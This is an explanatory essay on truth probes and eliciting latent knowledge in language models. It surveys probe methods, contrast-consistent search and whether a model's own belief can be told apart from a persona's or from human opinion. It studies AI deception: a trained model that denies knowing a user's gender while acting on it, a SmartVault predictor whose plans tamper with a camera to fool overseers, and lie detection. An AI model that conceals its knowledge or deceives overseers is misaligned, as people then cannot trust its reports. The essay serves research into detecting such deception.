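# Whether a language model's own beliefs stand out in its activations from other truth-like features, and how to test it

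## Truth probes, latent knowledge and the features that resemble it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. Such an assistant answers yes when asked whether the Earth orbits the Sun, but no when told to play Aristotle and asked again. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) begins with this pair of answers. Because the same network can produce both, they raise the question of what its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) represent when it gives the false one. The activations might represent that the Earth orbits the Sun, that Aristotle thinks the Earth stands still, or only that the model is about to output the word "no".

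A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Probes work well on uncontroversial facts, and the three kinds trained in *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) were 94–99% accurate on new statements. Researchers disagree about what probes detect. Some think a probe can isolate what the model itself takes to be true. Others think it detects whichever feature of the text is most prominent, or that a model has no belief apart from the character it is playing and the conversation it is in. The disagreement matters for lie detection, because a probe that follows the character would classify Aristotle's denial as honest.

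### How a truth probe works

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process them through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token and outputs an altered list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee mainly studied, the list has 4,096 entries. The information in the list changes from layer to layer. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that the representations of true and false statements separated in the early-middle layers of the models it examined, and in later layers for compound statements joined by "and". The choice of layer can therefore determine whether a probe works. When Sturgeon and colleagues applied a plain-text probe to chat-formatted text in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it still worked at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

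A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) for "Paris is in France" and (1, 3) for "Paris is in Japan". Weights of +1 and −1 turn these into +2 and −2, so a threshold at zero separates the two statements. In general the score is *w·x + b*, where *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* an offset. A squashing function then usually turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, called the truth direction. To find this direction, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a probe to 800 true and 800 false statements. Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler method, subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Both methods require someone to label the statements as true or false beforehand.

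*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations without using labels. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two copies, one with "Yes" attached and one with "No". The copies in this contrast pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" copies from that of each "Yes" copy, and does the same for "No". It then looks for a direction along which the two copies get opposite scores. That direction could represent truth or any other feature that flips when the answer flips.

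Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels either. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In a table of people's heights and weights, which tend to rise together, the first component would be roughly overall size. Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on the activations for sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the true ones separated from the false ones along the top two components. But they had written the sentences so that little else varied. When they took the activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. PCA finds whichever feature accounts for the most variation, and this is truth only in data where truth varies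 most.

Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Only the ranking matters, so lowering all six scores by 0.3 would not change the AUROC. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the probe separates the items well but ranks them the wrong way round, as it would if it followed a feature that runs opposite to truth in that dataset.

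### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Good results on known facts leave a gap that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described before most of this probing work existed. The paper's example is the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to humans. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must internally represent that the camera no longer shows the room. This is latent knowledge, which the model has but the footage does not reveal.

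One could try to extract the predictor's latent knowledge by training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. The training questions must be ones that humans can answer confidently. Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports that it is, say, in the robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

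The two reporters give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so they have the same training loss and the data provides no basis for selecting the honest one. If the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator has lower loss because it reproduces them. Otherwise, the two reporters differ only in cases like the tampered camera, where the translator says the diamond is no longer on the pedestal and the simulator says it is. *ARC's first technical report*, which the Alignment Research Center published to announce the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

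A truth probe is a very small reporter in this sense. People label its training statements, so each label is both the truth and what a person would say. The probe's size may help, because a weighted sum is too simple to simulate a human being. But the language model may already contain a feature that tracks what people would say, since such a feature helps predict human writing. If it does, a probe can use that feature without being any more complex.

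### Rivals to the model's own belief

What people would conclude is only one of the features a probe might track instead of the model's own belief. "Paris is in France" is true, almost everybody accepts it, nearly any character would too, it is a likely string of words, and an assistant told to be honest follows that instruction by saying it. A probe trained on such sentences could have learned any of these features. To find out which, we need statements for which the model's own belief differs from the rival feature.

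A common misconception can be used to separate a model's belief from human consensus. Many people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, but an assistant will normally answer that they use far more. This test doesn't reproduce the SmartVault problem, though, because experts agree with the assistant. To separate a model's belief from the best human opinion, an experimenter would need a statement whose truth the model has worked out and no person has, which would be hard to label.

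*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests for a persona's belief by telling a model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. Nora would therefore consider the true statement that the answer is 42 to be false. The prompt lets the reply agree or disagree with Nora's view, so a probe that scores 42 as false cannot be reacting to a breach of instructions. Real disagreements are less clear-cut, but Kozlowski and colleagues found something similar with political personas, which changed a fixed truth probe's scores on contested claims but mostly not on ordinary facts.

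Truth within a fiction is closely related to persona belief. For example, von Klinski and colleagues asked a model playing a wizard from the Harry Potter books whether a winged horse is a living animal, which is true in the books but not in reality. Unlike Nora, who is wrong about ordinary arithmetic, the wizard is right about his own world. A wizard who wrongly doubted winged horses would separate the two features, because the claim would be true in the fiction but the persona would not believe it.

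In negated sentences, likely text is often false. Marks and Tegmark give the example "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth and the log probability of the text correlated at 0.85 across their city sentences without negation, but at −0.63 across the negated ones and −0.89 across negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Von Klinski and colleagues also reversed the relation, using a quiz in which wrong answers earned points. After sixteen rounds, the false answer to "Is 11 a prime number?" had become much more likely than the true one.

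Compliance with instructions can also be confused with belief, because assistants learn honesty as one instruction among others, so a lie also breaks the rules. Von Klinski and colleagues separated the two with a prompt that asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. One candidate reply, "(13)", is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, and the other, "[11]", is wrong but follows it.

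The remaining feature is the model's upcoming output, which is harder to separate from belief because an honest model outputs what it believes. Burns and colleagues tried to separate the two by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. If the model then answers "No" to "Are cats mammals?", a probe that tracks the output should also read "No", while one that tracks knowledge should still read "Yes". The prefix had little effect on most of their models. The exception was UnifiedQA, where the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A later experiment points the other way. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe at the first turn of a dialogue, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer that the model kept. This movement alone doesn't show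 whether the probe was tracking the output or the model's belief had changed.

The rival features also coincide in role-play. When a model is prompted to play Aristotle, "the Earth stands still" is at once the character's belief, the answer that follows the instruction, the more likely text and the model's upcoming output. If a probe scores the sentence as true, it has failed to track the assistant's own belief about astronomy, but we can't tell from the score which of the other four features it tracked. The artificial cases with brackets and quiz points are useful because they separate these features.

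### What "its own belief" could mean

All of these comparisons need a standard for what the model itself believes. The easiest one to measure is the default assistant's stable answer. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as the stance that its ordinary assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. To check it, they draw five answers to each question under a plain helpful-assistant prompt, at a sampling temperature of 1 (which lets the answers vary), and discard questions on which the assistant gets the facts wrong. By this standard, the model in the Aristotle case believes that the Earth orbits the Sun, and its denial counts as a lie.

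Five samples are a fairly weak test. Even if all five have to agree, an answer that the model gives 80% of the time will pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Discarding the assistant's mistakes is a bigger problem, because belief and fact then never disagree in the data, and a probe that tracked fact would score as well as one that tracked belief. The definition also fails when the assistant has learned to conceal something, because the assistant would then give the same false answer all five times. Finally, the definition favors the assistant over the other characters the model can play, even though post-training teaches the assistant persona much as a prompt evokes Aristotle. Von Klinski and colleagues defend this choice on grounds of safety, because a user who reads a falsehood gets the same bad information whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

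A more generous standard counts any information one can recover from the model in some context. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that some earlier work treats a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context, while they require it to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. The generous standard includes knowledge that the assistant never volunteers, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that knowledge when it answers. It is also too broad, because a model that can play Aristotle must have his astronomy stored somewhere, and that astronomy is just as recoverable as Copernicus's. Recoverability therefore yields a set of candidate beliefs without showing which one is the model's own.

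The remaining standard is whether a state guides behaviour. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe otherwise, might have come to believe the claim, or might have learned to repeat it without any belief about it. They look for a state that also shows up in tasks other than the one in which the model lies. One model they trained holds that its user is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. When translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". Sturgeon and colleagues similarly use "belief" as shorthand for a probe's reading together with how often the model defends a claim when challenged and reasons from it afterwards.

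This comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by belief, but it has problems. It misses knowledge that bears on no task, because such knowledge doesn't affect behaviour. A model playing a role may also reason from the role's premises. If it explained the seasons by a moving Sun while playing Aristotle, it would seem to qualify as believing that the Sun moves, at least while the role lasted. Testing for hidden beliefs is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because showing that a model holds one requires a method that reveals it, and such a method is already a kind of lie detector. They checked for beliefs by reading the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, so their test set contains only beliefs that appear in that reasoning.

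## Ways to measure how strong a signal is

Testing whether the model's own belief is a stronger signal in its activations than a persona's requires a definition of "stronger" as well as a definition of belief. Researchers have measured at least five things that could count: how much of the variation in the activations a feature accounts for, how well a probe trained on labels can read it, whether it keeps its direction from one context to another, whether its readings are logically coherent, and whether altering it changes the model's output. A feature can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so two papers can seem to disagree about how strongly a model represents truth when they have measured different quantities.

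*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating a representation as belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Each criterion is a matter of degree. The four criteria correspond fairly closely to four of the five measurements. No criterion corresponds to the fifth, the share of variation, although PCA selects features by that alone.

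### Salience and readability

To measure salience, choose a direction *w* of length 1, compute every activation's score along it, and divide the variance of those scores by the total variance in all directions:

share of variance = *w*ᵀΣ*w* / tr(Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of activation entries varies together, and tr(Σ) is the sum of the entries' variances. PCA returns the direction with the largest share of this total variance, whether or not that direction separates true statements from false ones.

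Readability, or separability, is how well a labelled probe separates true statements from false ones. It can be measured by *d*, the gap between the average scores of the true and false statements divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If the groups are equal in size and the scores within each follow a bell curve, then AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that this textbook formula fitted their probes well. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of about 0.76, and a gap of four gives 0.998. Only variation along *w* affects the AUROC, so a large feature at right angles to *w* leaves it unchanged, however much that feature reduces *w*'s share of the variance.

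In real models, probes can separate true from false statements even when another direction accounts for more of the variance than truth does. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Probes trained on these statements reached an AUROC of about 1, although the truth direction at layer 25 accounted for only 3.3% of the variance and the largest direction perpendicular to it for 11.6%. Even 3.3% is far more than the 0.02% each direction would have if all 4,096 had equal variance. For statements that joined two facts with "and", the truth direction accounted for 29.3%, more than any direction perpendicular to it. Salience therefore depends on the kind of statement as well as on the model. It also depends on the layer. In the later layers of LLaMA-13B,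 Marks and Tegmark could still separate true from false statements linearly, but no longer along the top few principal components.

Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature because CCS often worked with very few unlabelled examples and simpler clustering methods also reached high accuracy. But these methods use contrast pairs, so the result shows only that truth can stand out among features that flip with the answer, not that it stands out in the activations generally. Even among those features, truth is not the only prominent one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that such methods return others, in some experiments a character's opinion.

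High readability is weak evidence if the wording of a statement gives its label away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with a floor, which is the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the text, such as short sequences of letters and words. On Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons ("Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four"), the floor reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a probe that does well there shows little about the model. Transfer to another subject was more informative. A floor trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. Garg expresses such a result as the fraction of the available room that the probe covers:

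(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

This makes it unlikely that the probe relied on wording. It could still have relied on common opinion, which isn't given in the sentence and has to come from what the model has learned.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion has the same limitation. It requires truth to be readable from the activations only on topics where the model ought to know the answer. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, starting with whether there are chairs in the room and leaving monetary policy for later. But the facts researchers can label with confidence are mostly ones people already agree on.

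### Stability and coherence

To check whether a truth direction is stable, researchers can train a probe in each of two contexts and compare the probes' directions. They usually measure the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare factual statements with probes trained on the same statements inside the template "Is the following correct? … Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. When they removed the word "Answer" from the end, the direction was again close to the one from bare statements, so putting the question first was not enough to cause the shift.

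Alternatively, one can freeze the probe from the first context and compute its AUROC in the second. The two checks need not agree. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries, but their data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probes can differ in the thousands of remaining dimensions and still give every statement nearly the same score. They therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

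Mahalanobis cosine = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte later found a wider gap on general language tasks, 94% compared with 6%. The relationship was weaker, at 79%, when the reference probe was built by subtracting averages. These results suggest that a low ordinary cosine between two truth probes is weak evidence that they read different features.

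Stability corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity, which requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for plants would fail, even if it were perfectly readable within each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, so a method could still count as uniform if the representation of truth moved to later layers for more complex sentences, as long as researchers could predict where to look.

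Coherence is how well a probe's scores for related statements fit together. If *s*(*x*) is the probe's score between 0 and 1 for statement *x*, then |*s*(*x*) + *s*(not *x*) − 1| should be close to 0, and so should |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)| when *x*′ is a paraphrase of *x*. CCS minimises the square of the first quantity, along with a penalty that stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Checking coherence requires no labels. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

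Herrmann and Levinstein recount earlier work in which the accuracy of some early probes on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were added. Poulis and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the layer. At layers 4 to 10, their probes for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, which means that "Paris is not in France" tended to score above "Paris is not in Australia". Such a probe may be detecting that Paris and France are associated. In the middle layers, the probes generalised well to negations. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation caused failures, but that a change of register (how formal or technical the language is) left the truth direction largely intact.

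A coherent feature isn't necessarily the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, and so is what would be true in some other possible world. The views of a consistent persona would also be coherent.

### Effect on the output

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers alter the activations along it and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave models a list of Spanish–English translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked false one. They added the truth direction to some of its activations and measured PD, the probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE. They then computed the normalized indirect effect (NIE):

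NIE = (PD for altered false statements − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

A value of 0 means the alteration had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

Two probes that classify about equally well can have very different effects. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between average activations on true and false statements gave a direction with an NIE of 0.85, while logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a labelled probe, gave only 0.37 on the same data. A large effect also doesn't establish that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark applied the same subtraction to likely and unlikely continuations of nonfactual text, and the resulting direction had an NIE of 0.68, lower than the 0.85 for truth but well above the 0.37 from logistic regression.

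Conversely, steering along a readable direction may do little to improve a model's answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found a direction that separated true from false statements across all the domains they trained on. Steering the model along this direction made its answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one domain raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones.

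Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use also requires the effect to be one a belief would have. If an intervention makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for the rain. This is hard to turn into a general test because a belief's effect depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but would use those beliefs to say different things.

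A persona's beliefs could meet all four criteria fairly well. Aristotle, for example, was right about most everyday matters, and many of his views are consistent with one another. While a model plays him, those views may well guide its output more than modern astronomy does. The criteria can help rule out superficial features of the text, but they don't determine whose belief a direction represents.

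### An invented example with two beliefs

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model represents its own belief about each statement and also a persona's, in this way:

activation = *a·t·u* + *b·p·v* + noise

The model's belief *t* is +1 if it believes the statement is true and −1 if it believes the statement is false, and *p* is the persona's belief, coded the same way. The directions *u* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the persona's belief moves the activations three times as far as the model's does. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction.

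First suppose that *t* and *p* are independent, so that they agree on half of the statements. The variance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 along *u* and 3² + 0.5² = 9.25 along *v*, so PCA returns *v*, the direction of the persona's belief. If we label the statements with the model's belief and score them along *u*, the two groups average +1 and −1. The gap of 2 is four times the standard deviation of the noise, which gives an AUROC of Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998. The model's belief can therefore be read almost perfectly along *u*, even though that direction has only 12% of the variance. Raising *b* to 30 would cut that share to about 0.14% and leave the AUROC along *u* unchanged.

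Poulis and colleagues note that some researchers choose which layer to probe by comparing the variance between the true and false groups with the variance within them, across all directions. They pick the layer where the ratio of the first to the second is highest. In the example, this ratio is only about 0.11 because the persona's belief adds so much variance within each group. These researchers might therefore pass over the layer for one where the model's belief is harder to read.

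If *t* and *p* agree on 90% of statements, as they might when the persona is wrong about only a few things, the average of *t·p* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The covariance between the two directions is then 0.8 × 1 × 3 = 2.4. The top component tilts away from *v* by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 2.4 / (9.25 − 1.25) = 0.6, so θ ≈ 15.5°. The table compares the top component with three other directions, using the sign of each direction's score to predict the model's belief.

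| Direction | Angle from *u* | Correct on all statements | Correct where *t* and *p* differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief direction *u* | 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Top principal component | 74.5° | 90% | almost 0% |
| Difference of averages | 67.4° | 90% | almost 0% |
| Fisher's discriminant | 9.8° | 98.2% | 83% |

The top component scores 90% against the model's belief, but it is wrong on nearly every statement where the model and the persona disagree, because it follows the persona's belief. Using labels doesn't necessarily prevent this. Subtracting the average activation of the statements the model takes to be false from that of the statements it takes to be true gives a direction almost as far from *u* as the top component is, since the persona's belief also differs between the two groups. Fisher's discriminant starts from the same difference but gives less weight to directions that vary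 a lot within each group, and it stays close to *u*. It is more accurate than *u* on the full set, because the persona's belief helps predict the model's when the two usually agree. On the statements where they disagree, the persona's belief is misleading, and the discriminant's accuracy falls to 83%. Choosing a probe by overall accuracy would therefore favor one that partly follows the persona.

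Measuring stability on the same data would not reveal the problem, because scores along *u* and *v* usually rise and fall together there. The two directions have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.71, although their ordinary cosine is 0. On a test set containing only disagreements, the Mahalanobis cosine would be −0.88. Measuring coherence wouldn't reveal the problem either if the persona is consistent, because negating a statement then reverses both *t* and *p*. The effect on the output depends on whether later layers use *u*, *v* or both, which the formula doesn't specify.

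An experimenter can tell whether a probe has found the model's belief or the persona's only from statements on which the two disagree. A random sample of 1,000 statements would contain about 100 of these if the persona were wrong about 10% of them, but only about one if it were wrong about one in a thousand, so the experimenter has to seek them out or construct them.

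## The view that a model's own belief can be singled out

Even when a model's belief and a persona's differ on a statement, someone has to say which answer is the model's. Nobody can do that for questions on which the model knows more than any person. Collin Burns, first author on the paper that introduced CCS, argues that researchers could still find the model's belief by searching its activations for properties that belief has and most other features lack. This search needs no human answers, so it would run the same way whether or not people can answer the questions. Burns therefore takes success on ordinary questions as some evidence that the search would work on harder ones. He assumes that the model isn't actively trying to obscure its representations.

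### Why truth might be easy to find

Representing whether text is true helps a model predict what comes next, because accurate text tends to continue accurately. A model that has read nine correct answers in a quiz can predict the tenth better if it represents that those answers were correct. Language models learn to represent whether a review is hostile because that helps them predict the rest of it, and Burns expects a capable enough model to represent truth for the same reason.

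The representation may also be simple. Neural networks often represent meaningful properties as directions. In word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Even when an image network learns without category labels, a weighted sum of its activations can sort pictures by category. If truth is like these properties, a linear probe should be able to detect it.

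Finally, truth is logically consistent. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same topic and much the same style, but exactly one is true. A search for features that reverse under negation will therefore exclude topic, style and most other things a model represents. It won't exclude the opinions of a consistent persona. Burns accepts that the search will find some such features, but claims there will be few.

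### The CCS loss

CCS turns the rule about negation into a quantity that a computer can minimise. For each contrast pair, let *p*₊ be the probe's score for the copy that ends in "Yes" and *p*₋ its score for the copy that ends in "No". As in the coherence check above, the two scores should add up to 1, and the first term of the loss penalises any departure from that:

consistency = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]²

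The second term is the penalty that stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5:

confidence = min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

This is small only if at least one of the two scores is close to 0. On its own, it too has a useless solution: scoring everything 0. Only the sum of the two terms forces one score towards 0 and the other towards 1. Burns and colleagues average this sum over all the contrast pairs and adjust the probe's weights *w* and offset *b* to minimize it. The table shows the loss for some invented scores on the question "Are cats mammals?"

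| *p*₊ ("Yes") | *p*₋ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, the method averages *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋. If *p*₊ is 0.8 and *p*₋ is 0.3, the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which counts as "Yes" because it is above 0.5.

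The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. Reversing the signs of *w* and *b* turns every score *s* into 1 − *s*. When the two scores in a pair add up to 1, this swaps them, and neither term of the loss changes. CCS can therefore find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without indicating which end is "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. That choice uses the labels of the test questions and prevents CCS from ever scoring below 50%.

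They also describe a way, in principle, to tell which end of the probe means "true" without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Japan" at opposite ends. One of them must be false, so the compound statement "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Japan" must be false too, and the end where it falls is the false end. This requires a model that can evaluate compound statements. It also can't show whose belief the probe has found. Nora, the character who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, would reject "7 × 6 is 13 and 7 × 6 is 42" just as the assistant does, so the procedure would work equally well on a probe for her beliefs.

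Later methods add more logical constraints. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that a model can predict from one another. The search sorts examples into logically related groups, finds the label in each group that the model is most confident of, and changes the others to fit. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) keeps the negation rule from CCS and also requires lines of reasoning that reach the same answer to get the same verdict. These constraints exclude more of the features that merely resemble truth, but they do not exclude the beliefs of a consistent persona.

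### What CCS achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model without worked examples and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. Some models favoured one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the threshold to make each answer come up half the time. They used a logistic regression probe with access to the labels as a ceiling. The table gives the accuracy for five of the models. The average leaves out the sixth, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

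| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain of 4 percentage points is about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the labelled probe. Without T5, the gain would be just under 2 points. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across the roughly nine prompts for each dataset was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

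CCS's gain over zero-shot prompting suggests that it doesn't merely recover the model's output. In a more direct test with DeBERTa, Burns and colleagues put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of a prompt about a product review, so that the model's output at the end carried little information about which word was right. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, while the model's output reached 71.6%. CCS probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

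The evidence from misleading prompts is weaker. The prefix of wrong answers included the claims that telescopes work by eye beams and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy with or without the prefix, but zero-shot prompting lost less than 2 points on average, so the prefix added few errors that could have affected CCS. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped more, but this is hard to interpret because prefixes with correct answers had similar effects. The strange prompt may have disrupted the model's answers without leading it to imitate errors. The difference between UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, and its decoder, which writes the answer, does fit Burns's view. CCS kept its accuracy on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's it dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers did.

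All of these figures measure agreement with the datasets' labels, which a probe for human opinion could also match. Burns himself says the results do not show that the models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, that CCS can tell a model's beliefs from human opinion, or that it can detect deliberate lies.

### From truth-like features to the model's belief

Burns goes further and guesses that the models of 2022 may have represented only something like "what a human would say is true". If so, CCS had no separate belief to find in them, and the real test would be on models that know things people don't.

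Burns gives a two-step argument that such a model would represent truth as well as human opinion. Suppose someone shows it a list of very hard questions with correct answers that the model can recognise as correct but no person can. A good predictor should continue the list with more correct answers, and to do so it has to register that the source of the text is truthful, not merely in line with human opinion. Truth would then help it predict text, as sentiment does. If ordinary text gives the model too little reason to do this, Burns suggests a prompt that makes a truthful, superhuman author seem possible. He also raises the difficulty that a model may have knowledge it never connects to sentences. For example, MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has a superhuman grasp of Go that it can't put into words.

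The rest of his plan for isolating the model's belief depends on four hypotheses. He expects a model to consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It may often be useful to compute whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it, but it's seldom useful to compute whether Bill Gates would accept it unless the prompt mentions him. One early critic replied that a model good at role-play might represent hundreds of political and philosophical outlooks. The critic allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal, and asked for experiments to test this.

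The next hypothesis is that researchers can list all the truth-like features. After CCS has found one, they could run it again, requiring the new feature to be uncorrelated with those already found, and continue until no further feature has a low loss. This could go wrong when two belief systems mostly agree. In the invented example above, where the persona shared 90% of the model's beliefs, the two sets of beliefs had a correlation of 0.8. If the search found the persona's beliefs first, a strict version of the requirement would exclude the model's. Researchers would have to run the search on statements chosen so that the candidates disagree about half the time, which is difficult before they know the candidates. A later proof that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss also casts doubt on whether the list would be short.

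Burns's third hypothesis is that the model's own belief is on the list, for the reasons he gives about hard questions. His last is that researchers can pick it out without labels. Choosing one of *N* candidates takes log₂ *N* bits, so two candidates require 1 bit, eight require 3, and 1,024 require 10. Burns usually imagines needing 1 to 3 bits and thinks that even 10 would make little difference. By comparison, specifying the correct answers to a thousand unrelated yes-or-no questions could take up to 1,000 bits. If he is right about the length of the list, producing it is most of the work of finding the model's belief.

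### Choosing a candidate without labels

If the only two candidates are human opinion and the model's belief, Burns would compare them on questions that no human can answer. The human-opinion feature should give scores near 0.5, because people don't know the answers, while the model's belief should give scores near 0 or 1 wherever the model knows. Researchers wouldn't need to know which answers are right. But the confidence term in CCS pushes scores away from 0.5, so the comparison would be fair only if they trained both probes on ordinary questions and then froze them.

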